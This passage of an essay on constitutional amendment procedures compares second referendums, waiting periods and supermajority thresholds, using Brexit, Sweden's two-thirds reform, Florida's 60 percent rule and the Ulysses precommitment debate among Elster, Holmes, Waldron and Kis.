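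The Commission also advises against requiring a minimum share of the whole electorate to vote Yes, since a government that wins a majority but still loses the referendum faces a difficult political situation. But Italy's 2001 amendment passed with the votes of little more than a fifth of the electorate, which is thin support for a constitutional change. Quorums address this by making some majorities insufficient, whereas a second vote would give people who stayed at home another chance to take part.

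### The confirmatory vote in Britain

All these arguments came up in Britain in 2018 and 2019. In June 2016, 51.9 percent of voters had chosen to leave the European Union, on a turnout of 72.2 percent. Theresa May's government negotiated a withdrawal agreement, which the House of Commons rejected three times between January and March 2019. A campaign called the People's Vote wanted a new referendum, and several Labour MPs proposed that parliament approve an agreement only if the public confirmed it. The Commons rejected versions of this idea by 295 votes to 268 on 27 March and by 292 to 280 on 1 April. The Conservatives won the election that December, and Britain left on 31 January 2020 without a further referendum.

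Supporters of a second Brexit referendum said that the 2016 ballot had offered "Leave" without any terms. Leaving could mean staying in the single market or trading with no agreement, and campaigners had described it in both ways. By the end of 2018 there was an agreement, but the public had not had a chance to vote on it. A popular vote would check what the government had negotiated, much as Article 138 lets Italians check what parliament has passed. A persistent majority could still get its way by voting to leave on those terms.

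Opponents replied that the government had told every household before the vote, "The Government will implement what you decide." They argued that voters had relied on this promise, and that many who rarely voted had turned out because of it. The proposal also differed from an Article 138 referendum in what a rejection would do. When Italians reject an amendment, the constitution stays as it was and no earlier popular vote is overturned. Most supporters of the British proposal wanted remaining in the EU to be the other option on the ballot, so rejecting the agreement would have overturned the people's own decision. A vote between the agreement and leaving without one would have settled only the terms of leaving, but few supporters wanted that.

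A ballot with all three options might have split people who wanted to leave between the agreement and no agreement, letting Remain win with less than half of the votes. Ranking the options or asking two questions in sequence could avoid this, but majority preferences might then form a cycle in which each option loses to one of the others, as Jackson and Yariv found with group plans. Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit estimated in 2018 that legislating for a referendum and holding it would take at least 22 weeks.

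The proposal seemed at first to treat the two results unevenly. Most of its supporters had voted Remain, and it is hard to imagine them asking for a second vote if Remain had won by the same margin. Their best answer was that only a Leave vote could lead to new terms, because leaving required a negotiation with an unknown outcome and staying did not. Leave supporters had a good reply. British voters had chosen to stay in the European Community in 1975, and it had since changed a great deal through treaties on which they had no vote. If unknown terms justify a later vote, they do so after either result.

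Promising a second Brexit referendum before the June 2016 vote would have removed most of the suspicion that its supporters only wanted to reverse the result. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative MP who later opposed the confirmatory vote, told the Commons in 2011 that there could be two referendums, with the second after a renegotiation. In May 2016 Nigel Farage, a leader of the Leave side, said that a 52 to 48 percent win for Remain would be unfinished business. That month William Oliver Healey, another Leave supporter, started a petition for a rule requiring a second referendum if the winning side got less than 60 percent of the vote on a turnout below 75 percent. He expected Remain to win. After Leave won, more than four million people signed the petition, most of them hoping to reverse the result, and Healey objected that they had hijacked it.

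## Supermajorities: requiring more than half

Healey's petition would have required another vote after a narrow result. Under an ordinary supermajority rule, a proposal that wins a majority but misses the threshold fails without another vote. In 2005 the Canadian province of British Columbia voted on a new electoral system. A citizens' assembly of 160 people, chosen almost at random, had studied the options for six weekends, attended public hearings and deliberated for six more weekends before recommending one. The government required 60 percent of the vote and a majority in 60 percent of the districts. The proposal carried 77 of the 79 districts but won only 57.7 percent of the vote, as the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg recounts in *Counting the Many*, so the old system stayed.

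A supermajority rule tests how large a majority is, while a delay or a repeated vote tests whether it lasts. Supporters who have studied a question, waited and voted again have done all they can to show that their choice is settled, but a supermajority rule can still block them. For example, a 60 percent rule would block a change for fifty years if 58 percent of the country supported it throughout that time.

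### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes produces a result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: only the number of votes on each side matters, and not who cast them.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
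- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied, one voter's change of mind in favour of an option makes it win, and extra support never makes a winning option lose.

A 60 percent rule violates neutrality. If 55 percent vote Yes, the proposal fails, and if everybody switches sides, so that 45 percent vote Yes, it still fails. Calling every result between 40 and 60 percent a tie restores neutrality on paper, but then one more vote at 55 percent does not break the tie, so the rule violates positive responsiveness. In practice, the status quo stays in place under either version.

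A supermajority rule gives No votes more weight. Under a 60 percent rule, it takes three Yes votes to balance two No votes, and under a two-thirds rule it takes two to balance one. The rule still satisfies anonymity, because anybody may vote No. But people who are content with the existing law will have the extra weight on their side at every vote.

May's neutrality condition is an exact test of whether a device treats both outcomes alike, but his theorem does not prove that a rule must do so. Michael Rappaport, a law professor who defends many supermajority rules, accepts in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that favouring one outcome needs a justification, and thinks good ones are often available.

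### Two kinds of error

One possible justification is that adopting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose 101 people vote, and each independently judges a proposal correctly with probability 0.55.

| Yes votes required | Chance of adopting a good proposal | Chance of adopting a bad proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (bare majority) | 84% | 16% |
| 57 | 42% | 1.4% |
| 61 (60 percent) | 16% | 0.1% |
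| 68 (two thirds) | 0.8% | almost 0 |

The 60 percent rule prevents nearly all mistaken adoptions, but it also defeats 84 percent of the good proposals. If half of all proposals are good, the rule does better than a bare majority only when a mistaken adoption is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection.

Even then a lower threshold may be better. In this model the odds that a proposal is good are (0.55/0.45) raised to the power of the Yes side's lead in votes. With 60 Yes votes and 41 No votes, the lead is 19 and the odds are about 45 to 1, yet the 60 percent rule rejects the proposal because 60 of 101 votes is just under 60 percent. That rule is best only if a wrongful adoption is at least 45 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If it is ten times as harmful, the best threshold is 57 votes.

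The argument gets weaker as the electorate grows. Among 10,001 such voters, a good proposal gets about 55 percent of the vote and a bad one about 45 percent, give or take half a point. A bare majority then decides correctly almost every time, while under a 60 percent rule nothing would pass. Random mistakes by individuals therefore cannot justify a supermajority in a referendum with millions of voters.

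Mistakes that many voters share can justify a supermajority rule. If a good proposal would normally win 55 percent of the vote and a bad one 45 percent, a misleading campaign that adds 8 points to Yes raises those results to 63 and 53 percent. A 60 percent rule then adopts only the good proposal, while a bare majority adopts both. A second vote would not help if the same campaign misled people again. But the threshold has to match the size and direction of the error. If the campaign adds only 4 points, the results are 59 and 49 percent, and the 60 percent rule rejects a good proposal that a bare majority would adopt. If the campaign favours No, raising the threshold makes things worse.

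### How a stricter rule changes votes

These figures assume that people vote the same way whatever the threshold is. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that this may be wrong. They studied juries that can convict only unanimously. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, which would be strong evidence of guilt. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that the others are probably right. If enough jurors do this, juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a bare majority.

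The same reasoning applies to the 101 voters. Under the 60 percent rule, a voter's choice decides the result only if exactly 60 of the other 100 vote Yes. If those 100 all vote according to their private judgment, a 60-40 split means the odds that the proposal is good are about 55 to 1, and one voter's own doubts barely change them. A voter who minds both errors equally should therefore vote Yes despite the doubts. But if every doubter did so, the votes would carry no information, so in the stable outcome about 19 percent of the doubters vote Yes and the rest vote No.

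With that mixture, the 60 percent rule adopts a good proposal about 77 percent of the time and a bad one about 18 percent of the time. A bare majority with sincere voters does better on both counts, adopting good proposals 84 percent of the time and bad ones 16 percent. The protection shown in the table disappears because voters relax their standards to compensate for the rule.

Few people in a referendum calculate like this. Legislators might, and those who expect a proposal to fail can also vote for it just to please its supporters. In their study of amendments to the United States Constitution, the law professor Rosalind Dixon and the economist Richard Holden acknowledge that members of Congress may have voted strategically for amendments because the remaining obstacles were so high (Dixon and Holden (2009), *Amending the Constitution*). A two-thirds vote in Congress may therefore overstate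 how many members want an amendment.

### Arguments for a higher threshold

Rappaport and his co-author John McGinnis defend supermajorities with arguments about bias and permanence. They think special interests push spending laws through legislatures more easily than the public interest warrants, and that a higher threshold offsets this shared error in favour of Yes. Schwartzberg counts sixteen American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes. The higher threshold helps only if the bias runs one way, but special interests also fight to keep subsidies and tax exemptions that a majority would like to abolish, and a rule that makes these harder to end protects the groups it should restrain.

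McGinnis and Rappaport argue that constitutional provisions should meet a higher standard because they bind for generations, while ordinary laws are easy to repeal. They expect a supermajority process to produce better provisions, partly because a provision that needs votes from several camps has to be acceptable to more people. In Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, Rappaport adds a historical argument. The Americans who wrote the Constitution wanted the restraints of the English system without a king or hereditary lords. They replaced the king's absolute veto with a presidential one that a supermajority of Congress can override, and they required a supermajority of the Senate to approve treaties and to convict on impeachment. The Constitution took effect only when nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

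Rappaport also compares a supermajority rule to a diet. Somebody who tends to overeat may deliberately make it harder to decide to eat, and nobody thinks this unreasonable. The comparison is openly paternalist, and it fits a waiting period better than a threshold. A dieter who still wants the cake after an hour's wait can eat it, whereas a 60 percent rule blocks a 58 percent majority however long it waits.

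Supermajorities can also be defended without supposing that voters make mistakes. When voters choose among more than two options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they might have done in a three-option Brexit referendum. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff worked out how large a majority must be to rule out such cycles. They assumed that each voter's favourite policy is a point on a map, that voters prefer policies nearer to their own point, and that opinion thins out steadily from a single centre. If policies differ along *n* dimensions, no rival can beat the average voter's favourite when the rival needs more than 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ⁿ of the votes. This threshold is half for one dimension, about 56 percent for two and 58 percent for three, and it never exceeds 63.2 percent, so 64 percent is always enough.

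The result is a good reason to think that a threshold somewhat above half can bring stability without requiring near-unanimity. It depends on opinion having one centre, which is least likely in a country split into two hostile camps. It also guarantees only that a law at the centre is safe. A law far from the centre can survive too, even if 60 percent want to replace it.

Dixon and Holden describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between two dangers. A low threshold lets a majority hurt a minority badly for a small benefit to itself, which they call oppression. A high threshold lets a small minority stop a change that would benefit many others, which they call blocking. The best threshold rises with the stakes, but in their model it falls as the number of voters rises, because blocking becomes more likely and each person is at less risk of belonging to an oppressed minority.

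Chance explains part of this. If each member of a chamber supports an amendment with probability 0.6, a chamber of 26, the size of the United States Senate when it represented thirteen states, has about a 23 percent chance of reaching two thirds. A chamber of 100 has about a 9 percent chance. Dixon and Holden call this effect "voting rule inflation". Assuming that the original thresholds were ideal for 1789, they calculate that by 2008 the ideal figures were 53 percent of the House of Representatives and 59 percent of the Senate, instead of two thirds, and 62 percent of the states, instead of three quarters. The original thresholds may not have been ideal, but anyone who defends them because the founders chose well has to explain why the same percentages still suit much larger bodies.

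### Schwartzberg's critique

Schwartzberg traces supermajority rules to medieval bodies that had aimed at unanimity, above all the cardinals who elected the pope. Requiring two thirds instead of everyone made decisions easier, since it allowed for some electors being mistaken or stubborn. Constitution-makers began using supermajorities to make decisions harder than under majority rule only in the last two centuries or so, and she thinks they do that job badly.

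Her main objection is that supermajority rules fail to respect citizens equally. Supporters of democracy have believed since ancient Athens that ordinary citizens judge well enough to govern. She argues that equal respect requires a voting rule to treat citizens' judgments as equally good, whereas a supermajority rule gives more weight to those who favour the status quo. She allows exceptions where the extra weight has a moral or factual basis, as in juries, and perhaps for a narrow set of civil and political rights. The jury exception is consistent with the calculation for the 101 voters, since most people think convicting an innocent person is many times worse than acquitting a guilty one.

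A defender could reply that a supermajority rule favours the existing law without implying anything about anybody's judgment, and that each citizen will sometimes be on the favoured side. This is a fair answer where opinions shift from issue to issue, but it is weaker where the same people benefit from the existing law for decades, for instance because they own most of the land.

Schwartzberg also doubts that supermajority rules protect minorities. A threshold protects any group large enough to block a change, whether that group is vulnerable or powerful. American senators used the filibuster, which now takes three fifths of the Senate to end, against civil rights laws. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights under the United States Constitution, had the approval of 35 states when its deadline passed in 1982, three short of the required 38. Seven more votes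 in three state senates would have been enough. Dixon and Holden list it among four amendments that rising thresholds may have stopped, along with one that would have banned same-sex marriage.

A higher threshold can even take away a minority's influence. In a council with eight members, for example, two parties might have three seats each and a third party two. If five votes are enough, any two parties can pass a law, so the small party is as useful a partner as the others. If six are required, the two larger parties are the only pair that can, and neither needs the small one. If seven are required, every party has a veto, but the small party cannot change a law that harms it unless both others agree.

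### Majority votes separated in time

Schwartzberg thinks judgments worth counting take time and deliberation to form, and she proposes "complex-majoritarian institutions" that would slow constitutional decisions but still let a majority make them. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, describes her model for amendments as legislative votes separated in time, followed by ratification. Virginia's procedure is close to this.

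Posner objects that Schwartzberg's proposal is inconsistent. Schwartzberg criticises supermajorities for favouring the status quo, but requiring a majority to win several times also favours the status quo unless preferences stay the same, which Posner thinks unlikely. He adds that deliberation can come about in other ways.

He is right that both devices break neutrality, but a 60 percent rule breaks it much more than a double vote does. With noise of 2 points in each result, a measure needs true support of about 51.1 percent for an even chance of winning two votes, and of 60 percent for an even chance under a 60 percent rule. If 55 percent of voters support it, it wins both of two votes with probability 0.99 and reaches 60 percent in a single vote with probability 0.006. Nor is a majority so unlikely to last. Nevada's voters have confirmed 15 of the 19 amendments that came back to them. When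 a majority does not last, the second vote reveals this, and a soft paternalist has a legitimate reason to want to know it.

Repeated majorities can also be better evidence than one large majority. Suppose the 101 voters consider a proposal twice, with fresh and independent judgments, and 56 vote Yes each time. The two leads of 11 votes add up to 22, and the odds that the proposal is good are about 83 to 1. A single vote with 61 in favour gives a lead of 21 and odds of about 68 to 1. The 60 percent rule accepts the proposal that won 61 votes once but rejects the one that won 56 votes twice, even though the evidence for the rejected proposal is stronger. This advantage of repeated votes depends on the errors being independent.

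Posner's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that clubs, companies and charities all over the world adopt supermajority rules although nobody forces them to. Their members evidently want stable rules and fear that a passing majority will take what belongs to the rest. But members who dislike a club's rules can leave, and the people who set up a club usually agree on its purpose. Citizens have neither protection against a bad status quo. The practice of voluntary groups is therefore good evidence that people want some guard against majorities, but weaker evidence that a supermajority threshold is the best guard for a state.

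### Sweden moves to two thirds

Sweden has long amended its constitution by the kind of procedure that Schwartzberg prefers, with two bare-majority votes and an election in between, and has now added a supermajority. In February 2020 the government asked an all-party inquiry to review the amendment procedure and the protection of the courts. The background was the weakening of courts elsewhere in Europe. The constitutional lawyer Mikael Ruotsi, in *Defending Democracy*, takes this to mean Hungary and Poland. In March 2023 the inquiry recommended requiring two thirds of all members of the Riksdag at the second vote, and no party dissented.

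The government introduced a bill along these lines in April 2025. The committee report on it, the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, sets out the new procedure:

- At the first vote, more than half of all 349 members must support an amendment, so it needs 175 votes. Until now it has been enough to win a majority of those voting.
- At the second vote, after the election, two thirds of all members must support it. That is 233, so 117 can block it, and an absent member counts as a No.
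- The proposal must reach the chamber at least ten months before the election, instead of nine, and the first vote must normally take place at least four months before it. Five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution can waive either deadline.

The four-month rule no longer allows a first vote just before an election. Under this rule, the Riksdag's first vote on the amendments on abortion, citizenship and association, held on 20 May 2026, would have been a week too late for an election on 13 September. Their bill would also have missed the ten-month deadline.

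In explaining the change, the government credited the old procedure with preventing hasty decisions, making room for public debate and giving some guarantee that a stable majority of voters accepts a change. Those are soft paternalist aims, and the government thought the procedure had served them well. It wanted a higher threshold because opinion might change in future, putting democracy, the rule of law and basic rights under pressure. It was therefore worried about a majority that had thought the matter over for years and still wanted to weaken the courts. Blocking such a majority for its own good is hard paternalism, which is harder to justify than blocking it to protect the people it would harm.

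The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that had become the second largest in 2022, turned against the plan in May 2025. Rubbestad's motion for the party, *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165 Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, argued that two votes and an election already protected the constitution, and that the plan would let a relatively small minority block changes that were urgent, necessary or purely technical. The Swedish constitution is unusually detailed, and the Riksdag had amended its main law 45 times since 1975. The party wanted to require a two-thirds majority only for provisions central to democracy, and a bare majority for the rest.

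Uppsala University and others had raised similar concerns during the public consultation. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) reports that an expert on the inquiry was among the critics. The government replied that it was hard to say which provisions mattered most, and that marking some as more important could weaken the standing of the others. Other countries have solved this problem. Spain, for example, reserves its most demanding procedure for core provisions. A tiered rule would also have been easier to defend as protection for minorities, because minorities rarely need a veto over technical corrections.

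Hans Ekström, a Social Democrat, opened the chamber debate of 1 October 2025 by saying that two thirds was already Swedish practice. He criticised the Sweden Democrats for treating a third of the members as a small minority, and reminded them that they had backed the proposal in the inquiry (Riksdag 2025). Martin Westmont, who spoke next for the Sweden Democrats, objected that a minority would have a veto over the will of the majority, and that the Riksdag might be unable to revoke citizenships obtained on false grounds. Ulrik Nilsson of the conservative Moderates argued more generally that parties should settle their political disagreements in debate and keep them out of the constitution, so that it contains only what nearly everyone accepts.

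Nilsson's argument works well for a constitution that contains only what nearly everyone accepts. Sweden's constitution also contains provisions on EU membership and the grounds for banning associations, about which parties disagree. *Sweden Deserves a Referendum over its Constitutional Changes* (2025), an opinion piece in The Conservative supporting the Sweden Democrats, complained that the reform would let the Social Democrats protect a constitution they had largely shaped.

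The Riksdag approved the bill that day. Two weeks later, 38 Sweden Democrats asked for a referendum on it alongside the 2026 election. They needed 117 votes but got 70 on 21 October, with 257 against and 22 members absent, according to the Riksdag (2025). Ruotsi had noted in 2023 that no minority had ever used this right to force a referendum. The reform makes the right less valuable, because 117 members can now defeat an amendment at the second vote without asking the voters. The right will mainly interest a minority that expects to lose seats at the election.

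After the election the new Riksdag had to accept or reject the whole package, including the provisions on the courts, which the Sweden Democrats largely supported. Ruotsi had suggested splitting the bill to avoid this. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag adopted it by 284 votes to 61 (Teige 2026, *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*). The party totals in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) show that all the votes against came from the Sweden Democrats. The vote easily exceeded the two-thirds majority that the new rule requires from 1 April 2027.

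Under the rule, both sides of Swedish politics can block an amendment in the new Riksdag. The Social Democrats have 99 seats, 18 too few to block one alone, but they can do so with the Left Party's 30. The Moderates and the Sweden Democrats have 132 between them, so they can block one too. Westmont's example turned out to be less worrying than he feared, at least for now. The three parties that filed reservations against the citizenship amendment hold at most 96 seats, so they could not have stopped it under the new rule either.

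On the same day, the Riksdag approved a supermajority rule with a narrower scope. From January 2027, dismissing one of the parliamentary ombudsmen, who supervise public authorities, will require the votes of three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members (Karpmyr 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*). A threshold suits this decision well because the majority that might want to dismiss an ombudsman is often the one whose government the ombudsman supervises, and keeping an official in post for the time being harms few people.

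### Florida's 60 percent rule

Florida has required 60 percent of the vote for amendments to its constitution since 2006, when voters raised the threshold from a bare majority. In 2024 four amendments won a majority but failed. An amendment to protect abortion until a fetus is viable got about 57 percent, one to legalise recreational marijuana got about 56 percent, one on partisan school board elections got about 55 percent, and one on public campaign financing got just over 50 percent. The state's ban on most abortions after six weeks stayed in force.

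On 3 November 2026 a majority again fell short of the required 60 percent, when Amendment 1 won 59.3 percent in the election-night count (Venkatasubban (2026), *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*). It would have raised the maximum size of the state's reserve fund from 10 to 25 percent of a year's general revenue, and required the legislature to pay in up to $750 million a year. The amendment was itself a kind of precommitment, because it would have made legislators save and allowed some withdrawals only with the approval of two thirds of both chambers. A rule meant to encourage caution therefore defeated a cautious measure, because the threshold applies to prudent and reckless changes alike.

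Nevada's experience suggests a defence of Florida's rule. In Nevada, support fell by an average of 8.7 points between the first vote and the second. If support for Florida's abortion measure had fallen as much in a second vote, it would have dropped from 57.2 to 48.5 percent. With a drop that size, a measure needs nearly 59 percent in the first vote to expect a majority in the second, so a 60 percent rule could be a cheaper substitute for a second vote. British Columbia offers some evidence for this, as only 39 percent were in favour when it voted again on the same electoral system in 2009.

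The defence is weaker than it looks. Some of Nevada's decline in support may come from opponents saving their campaign for the second vote. Florida's opponents have no reason to wait, because they have only one chance to win. Governor Ron DeSantis, for example, campaigned hard against both the abortion and marijuana amendments in 2024. The average decline is also a poor guide to any particular case, since support for medical marijuana in Nevada rose between the votes. The decisive difference is that winning a majority twice is not enough in Florida. If the abortion amendment returned to the ballot and won 57 percent again, there would be as much evidence of a settled majority as Nevada requires, but the amendment would still fail.

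### Do thresholds decide how often constitutions change?

All these arguments assume that the formal threshold matters, but political scientists who compare countries disagree about how much. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), found that existing measures of amendment difficulty predict poorly how often countries amend their constitutions. Amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is a good idea, whatever the issue, was a better predictor. They estimated it from how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

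In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), George Tsebelis argues that formal amendment rules matter. He built an index of rigidity based on whose agreement an amendment requires and by what majorities, and compared it with the number of significant amendments in democracies. Countries with rigid procedures rarely make significant amendments, while those with flexible procedures may make many or few. A flexible procedure is necessary for frequent change but does not cause it, which helps explain why studies that look for a simple average effect find so little.

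The two findings are compatible, and Sweden illustrates both. Its formal rule required only a bare majority, but Ruotsi observes that governments did not pursue constitutional reforms that either the Social Democrats or the Moderates opposed. This custom in effect raised the threshold, yet the Riksdag still passed amendments often. The two-thirds rule will change little unless a future majority abandons the custom, which is the case the inquiry had in mind.

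Very rigid amendment rules may also lead people to work around a text they cannot change, and then neither a majority nor a supermajority has approved the new arrangement. Dixon and Holden cite scholars who argue that American politicians, unable to amend the Constitution, have turned to appointing Supreme Court judges who will interpret it differently. Ekström gave a Swedish example when he rejected the idea of an unamendable clause. The constitution of 1809 stated that the king alone governed the realm, and this wording remained long after ministers answerable to parliament had taken over.

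### Whom a threshold protects

It is sometimes reasonable to doubt a narrow majority, because one campaign can mislead millions of people in the same direction, and Nevada's results show that a first vote often overstates lasting support. But a supermajority threshold rejects the proposal without testing whether the doubt is justified. In Sweden there will be less reason for this doubt, because an amendment reaches the two-thirds vote only after a first vote, months of debate and an election.

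A majority that stays below the threshold cannot pass its proposal, however long it lasts. The rule is hard paternalism toward the majority's members if its purpose is their own good. It is as if Mill's officer held back a man who knows the bridge is unsafe, has thought about it for years and has a reason to cross. The majority can try to persuade more people, as supporters of any cause must, but the officer does not require the walker to persuade other pedestrians before crossing. In Sweden and Florida, the majority cannot simply repeal the rule either, because the threshold also applies to changing the threshold.

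The rule also makes it harder only to change the constitution, not to keep it as it is, so like Nevada's double vote it makes a mistaken amendment harder to undo. If 60 percent of Florida's voters adopt an amendment and a third of them later regret it, 60 percent now oppose it, which is just enough to repeal it. If only a quarter of them regret it, 55 percent oppose the amendment but cannot repeal it.

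A supermajority rule is better defended as protection for people whom the majority might harm. Mill's principle allows society to restrain people who injure others even when their choice is settled, so this defense still works when the rule blocks a persistent majority. In 2008 California's voters took away the right of same-sex couples to marry with 52.3 percent of the vote. A 60 percent rule would have stopped them, and its defenders would not have had to claim that the majority was confused.

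This defence works only if the vote threatens an identifiable group or the rules by which a minority can become a majority, such as those on elections, courts and ombudsmen. The status quo must also protect the group. The 60 percent rule works against Floridians who want an abortion after six weeks, because the status quo is the threat to them.

The group must also have enough allies. To defeat a proposal under simple majority rule, a group with 10 percent of the votes needs the support of about 44 percent of the other voters. Under a 60 percent rule it needs just over a third of them, and under a two-thirds rule about 26 percent. A small group that most people dislike will not find that many allies, and a court that enforces its rights is likely to protect it better than any threshold.

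## Who adopts the rule: binding oneself and binding others

Paternalism means interfering with someone without their consent, so a restraint that people choose for themselves is not paternalism, however strict it is. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party cannot fairly complain if the friend later refuses to hand them back. If a people adopts a two-thirds rule in the same spirit, a majority that falls short of two thirds is blocked by the people's own earlier decision, not by a guardian. Whether the comparison holds depends on who adopted the rule and whom it restrains.

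### Ulysses and the electorate

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him until the ship has passed the island, however much he begs. By keeping him tied, the crew carry out his own wishes rather than overrule him.

Writers have long compared constitutions to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the social theorist Jon Elster, quotes a passage in which Spinoza likens Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) collects later versions of the comparison. The American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and the economist Friedrich Hayek described them as Peter Sober binding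 Peter Drunk. Elster suggested in 1979 that regular elections might be an electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness".

The comparison fits some rules well. Suppose a parliament has lived through several panics and decides, in a quiet year, that no emergency decree may last more than thirty days without a new vote. Its members know from experience what mistake they are likely to make, and they restrain themselves only for as long as the danger lasts.

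### Holmes: a people needs rules before it can decide anything

Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) asks how government by consent can allow a convention to pre-empt the consent of later generations. According to Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Holmes answers that a collection of individuals can't act as a people until it has settled on a way of making decisions. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, no decision would stand. Framers who make the basic procedure hard to change therefore enable later generations to govern themselves, even if those generations are perfectly rational.

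The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that this is not precommitment. Ulysses rules out a particular act, whereas a people that chooses a procedure accepts any decision the procedure produces. Waldron calls this a "procedural pre-decision".

Holmes's argument supports waiting periods, repeated votes and supermajorities equally. It is a good reason not to let a majority change the voting rules in the middle of a dispute. But two bare-majority votes with an election in between are as definite a procedure as a 60 percent threshold, and people can plan around either, so someone who wants the threshold needs a further argument for it.

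### Elster's change of mind

By 2000 Elster had come to think he had underestimated how different a society is from a single person. Constitutions, he wrote, "may bind others rather than being acts of self-binding", and they may not be able to bind anybody.

Unlike Ulysses, a governing party that expects to lose the next election and requires two thirds of parliament to change its laws is binding its successors. Even without such motives, people who vote for a restraint often expect it to restrict mainly their opponents.

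Elster also withdrew his remark about elections, saying that no electorate had ever introduced them to restrain itself. He had mistaken a useful effect for a purpose. It would be a similar mistake to treat the British House of Lords' power to delay legislation as a safeguard the British people requested against their own haste, since that power is the remnant of an old veto.

He doubts whether constitutions can bind a people because a people has no equivalent of Ulysses's sailors, who were free to act while he was tied up. If officials, judges and citizens all stop obeying a constitution, nobody outside the people can hold them to it. Still, in 2026 a Virginia court annulled an amendment that voters had just approved, so constitutional limits can bind voters if officials accept them.

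Rothwell thinks both doubts rest on the mistaken idea that a real commitment must be one's own choice. She argues that circumstances outside people's control often commit them to things. Even if she is right, this doesn't answer the charge of paternalism, which depends on consent. A citizen may be committed to a rule he never chose and still object that others restrain him for his own good.

### Waldron's objections

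Waldron denies that the Ulysses story justifies constitutional limits that judges enforce against elected legislatures. Kis reports two main objections. One starts from disagreement:

1. Ulysses may bind himself because he is clear-headed now and expects to be out of his mind later. He regards the first state as his real self and disowns the second.
2. Citizens disagree about justice and rights in good faith, and they go on disagreeing for generations.
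3. When a later majority wants something that the framers prohibited, the usual explanation is that the distribution of opinions has changed. The later majority is not drunk or enchanted.
4. So there is no reason to treat the framers' view as what the people really think and the later majority's view as a lapse.

The other starts from independent judgement:

1. Ulysses gives his crew an exact instruction, and they follow it without having to decide anything for themselves.
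2. Constitutional principles such as equality or free speech are abstract, and people disagree about what they require.
3. Judges who apply them must therefore rely on their own judgement.
4. A people that hands these questions to judges gives up part of its self-government, even if it does so willingly and for good reasons.

Waldron, the leading critic of constitutional precommitment, accepts that peoples can panic. But he says that panics pass, and he recommends a waiting period, which could deal with them while leaving the final decision to a majority.

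### Which devices the objections reach

The objection from disagreement applies only if a rule lets one opinion prevail over another that is just as clear-headed. A waiting period or second vote does so only temporarily. A view that keeps its majority will win in the end, so nobody has to decide whether the majority in May or the majority in November is the people's real self. The objection from independent judgement doesn't apply either, provided that the constitution fixes the rule in advance, because counting three months or two elections takes no more interpretation than seeing that the ship has passed the island.

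A rule still depends on someone's judgement if that person can decide whether it applies. New York's governor can waive the three-day wait for a bill, and the Danish and Irish governments chose whether to hold second referendums on European treaties.

| Device | Can it defeat a lasting majority? | Must somebody use judgement to apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period or second vote fixed in advance | No | No |
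| Waiting period that an official may waive | No | Yes |
| Repeat referendum that a government may call | Yes, if it keeps asking until the answer changes | Yes |
| Supermajority | Yes | No |
| Court that can annul laws | Yes, unless the majority can amend the constitution | Yes |

A supermajority rule is easier to apply than a waiver, since it takes only arithmetic, but it is more vulnerable to the objection from disagreement. If 59 percent of voters want an amendment after years of argument, a 60 percent rule lets the other 41 percent block it, and nobody can plausibly claim that this minority is the sober part of the people.

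### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that citizens disagree in good faith and that judges use their own judgement, but he rejects Waldron's conclusion. He argues that these objections would also count against parliaments, which Waldron regards as a form of self-government. Representatives sometimes vote against what most citizens want, and they are not bound by instructions. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives is not free. Kis finds that absurd, and anyone who agrees needs a broader model of precommitment than the story of Ulysses.

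In Kis's model, a people chooses between procedures rather than between a sane and an insane self. It has reason to commit itself to the procedure more likely to produce correct decisions. Kis thinks people who disagree about particular laws can still agree on which procedure that is, because some evidence about procedures doesn't depend on anyone's view of the results. His main example is the choice between representative government and direct popular votes. Most voters have little reason to study a complicated question, whereas a legislator has more influence on the result, is paid to study such questions, and has a motive to listen to groups whose votes might decide the next election. Unlike millions of voters, an assembly can also hold a debate with an agenda and deadlines.

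Kis also replaces exact instructions with control after the event. Voters cannot tell their representatives how to vote, but they can remove them. Similarly, a legislature cannot instruct a constitutional court, but it can overrule a decision by amending the constitution. Kis thinks courts are useful because politicians sometimes give in to voters they believe are misinformed, and anyone harmed as a result can take the case to judges who do not depend on votes. Amendment should be quite difficult, but a broad and lasting coalition with strong public support should always be able to succeed.

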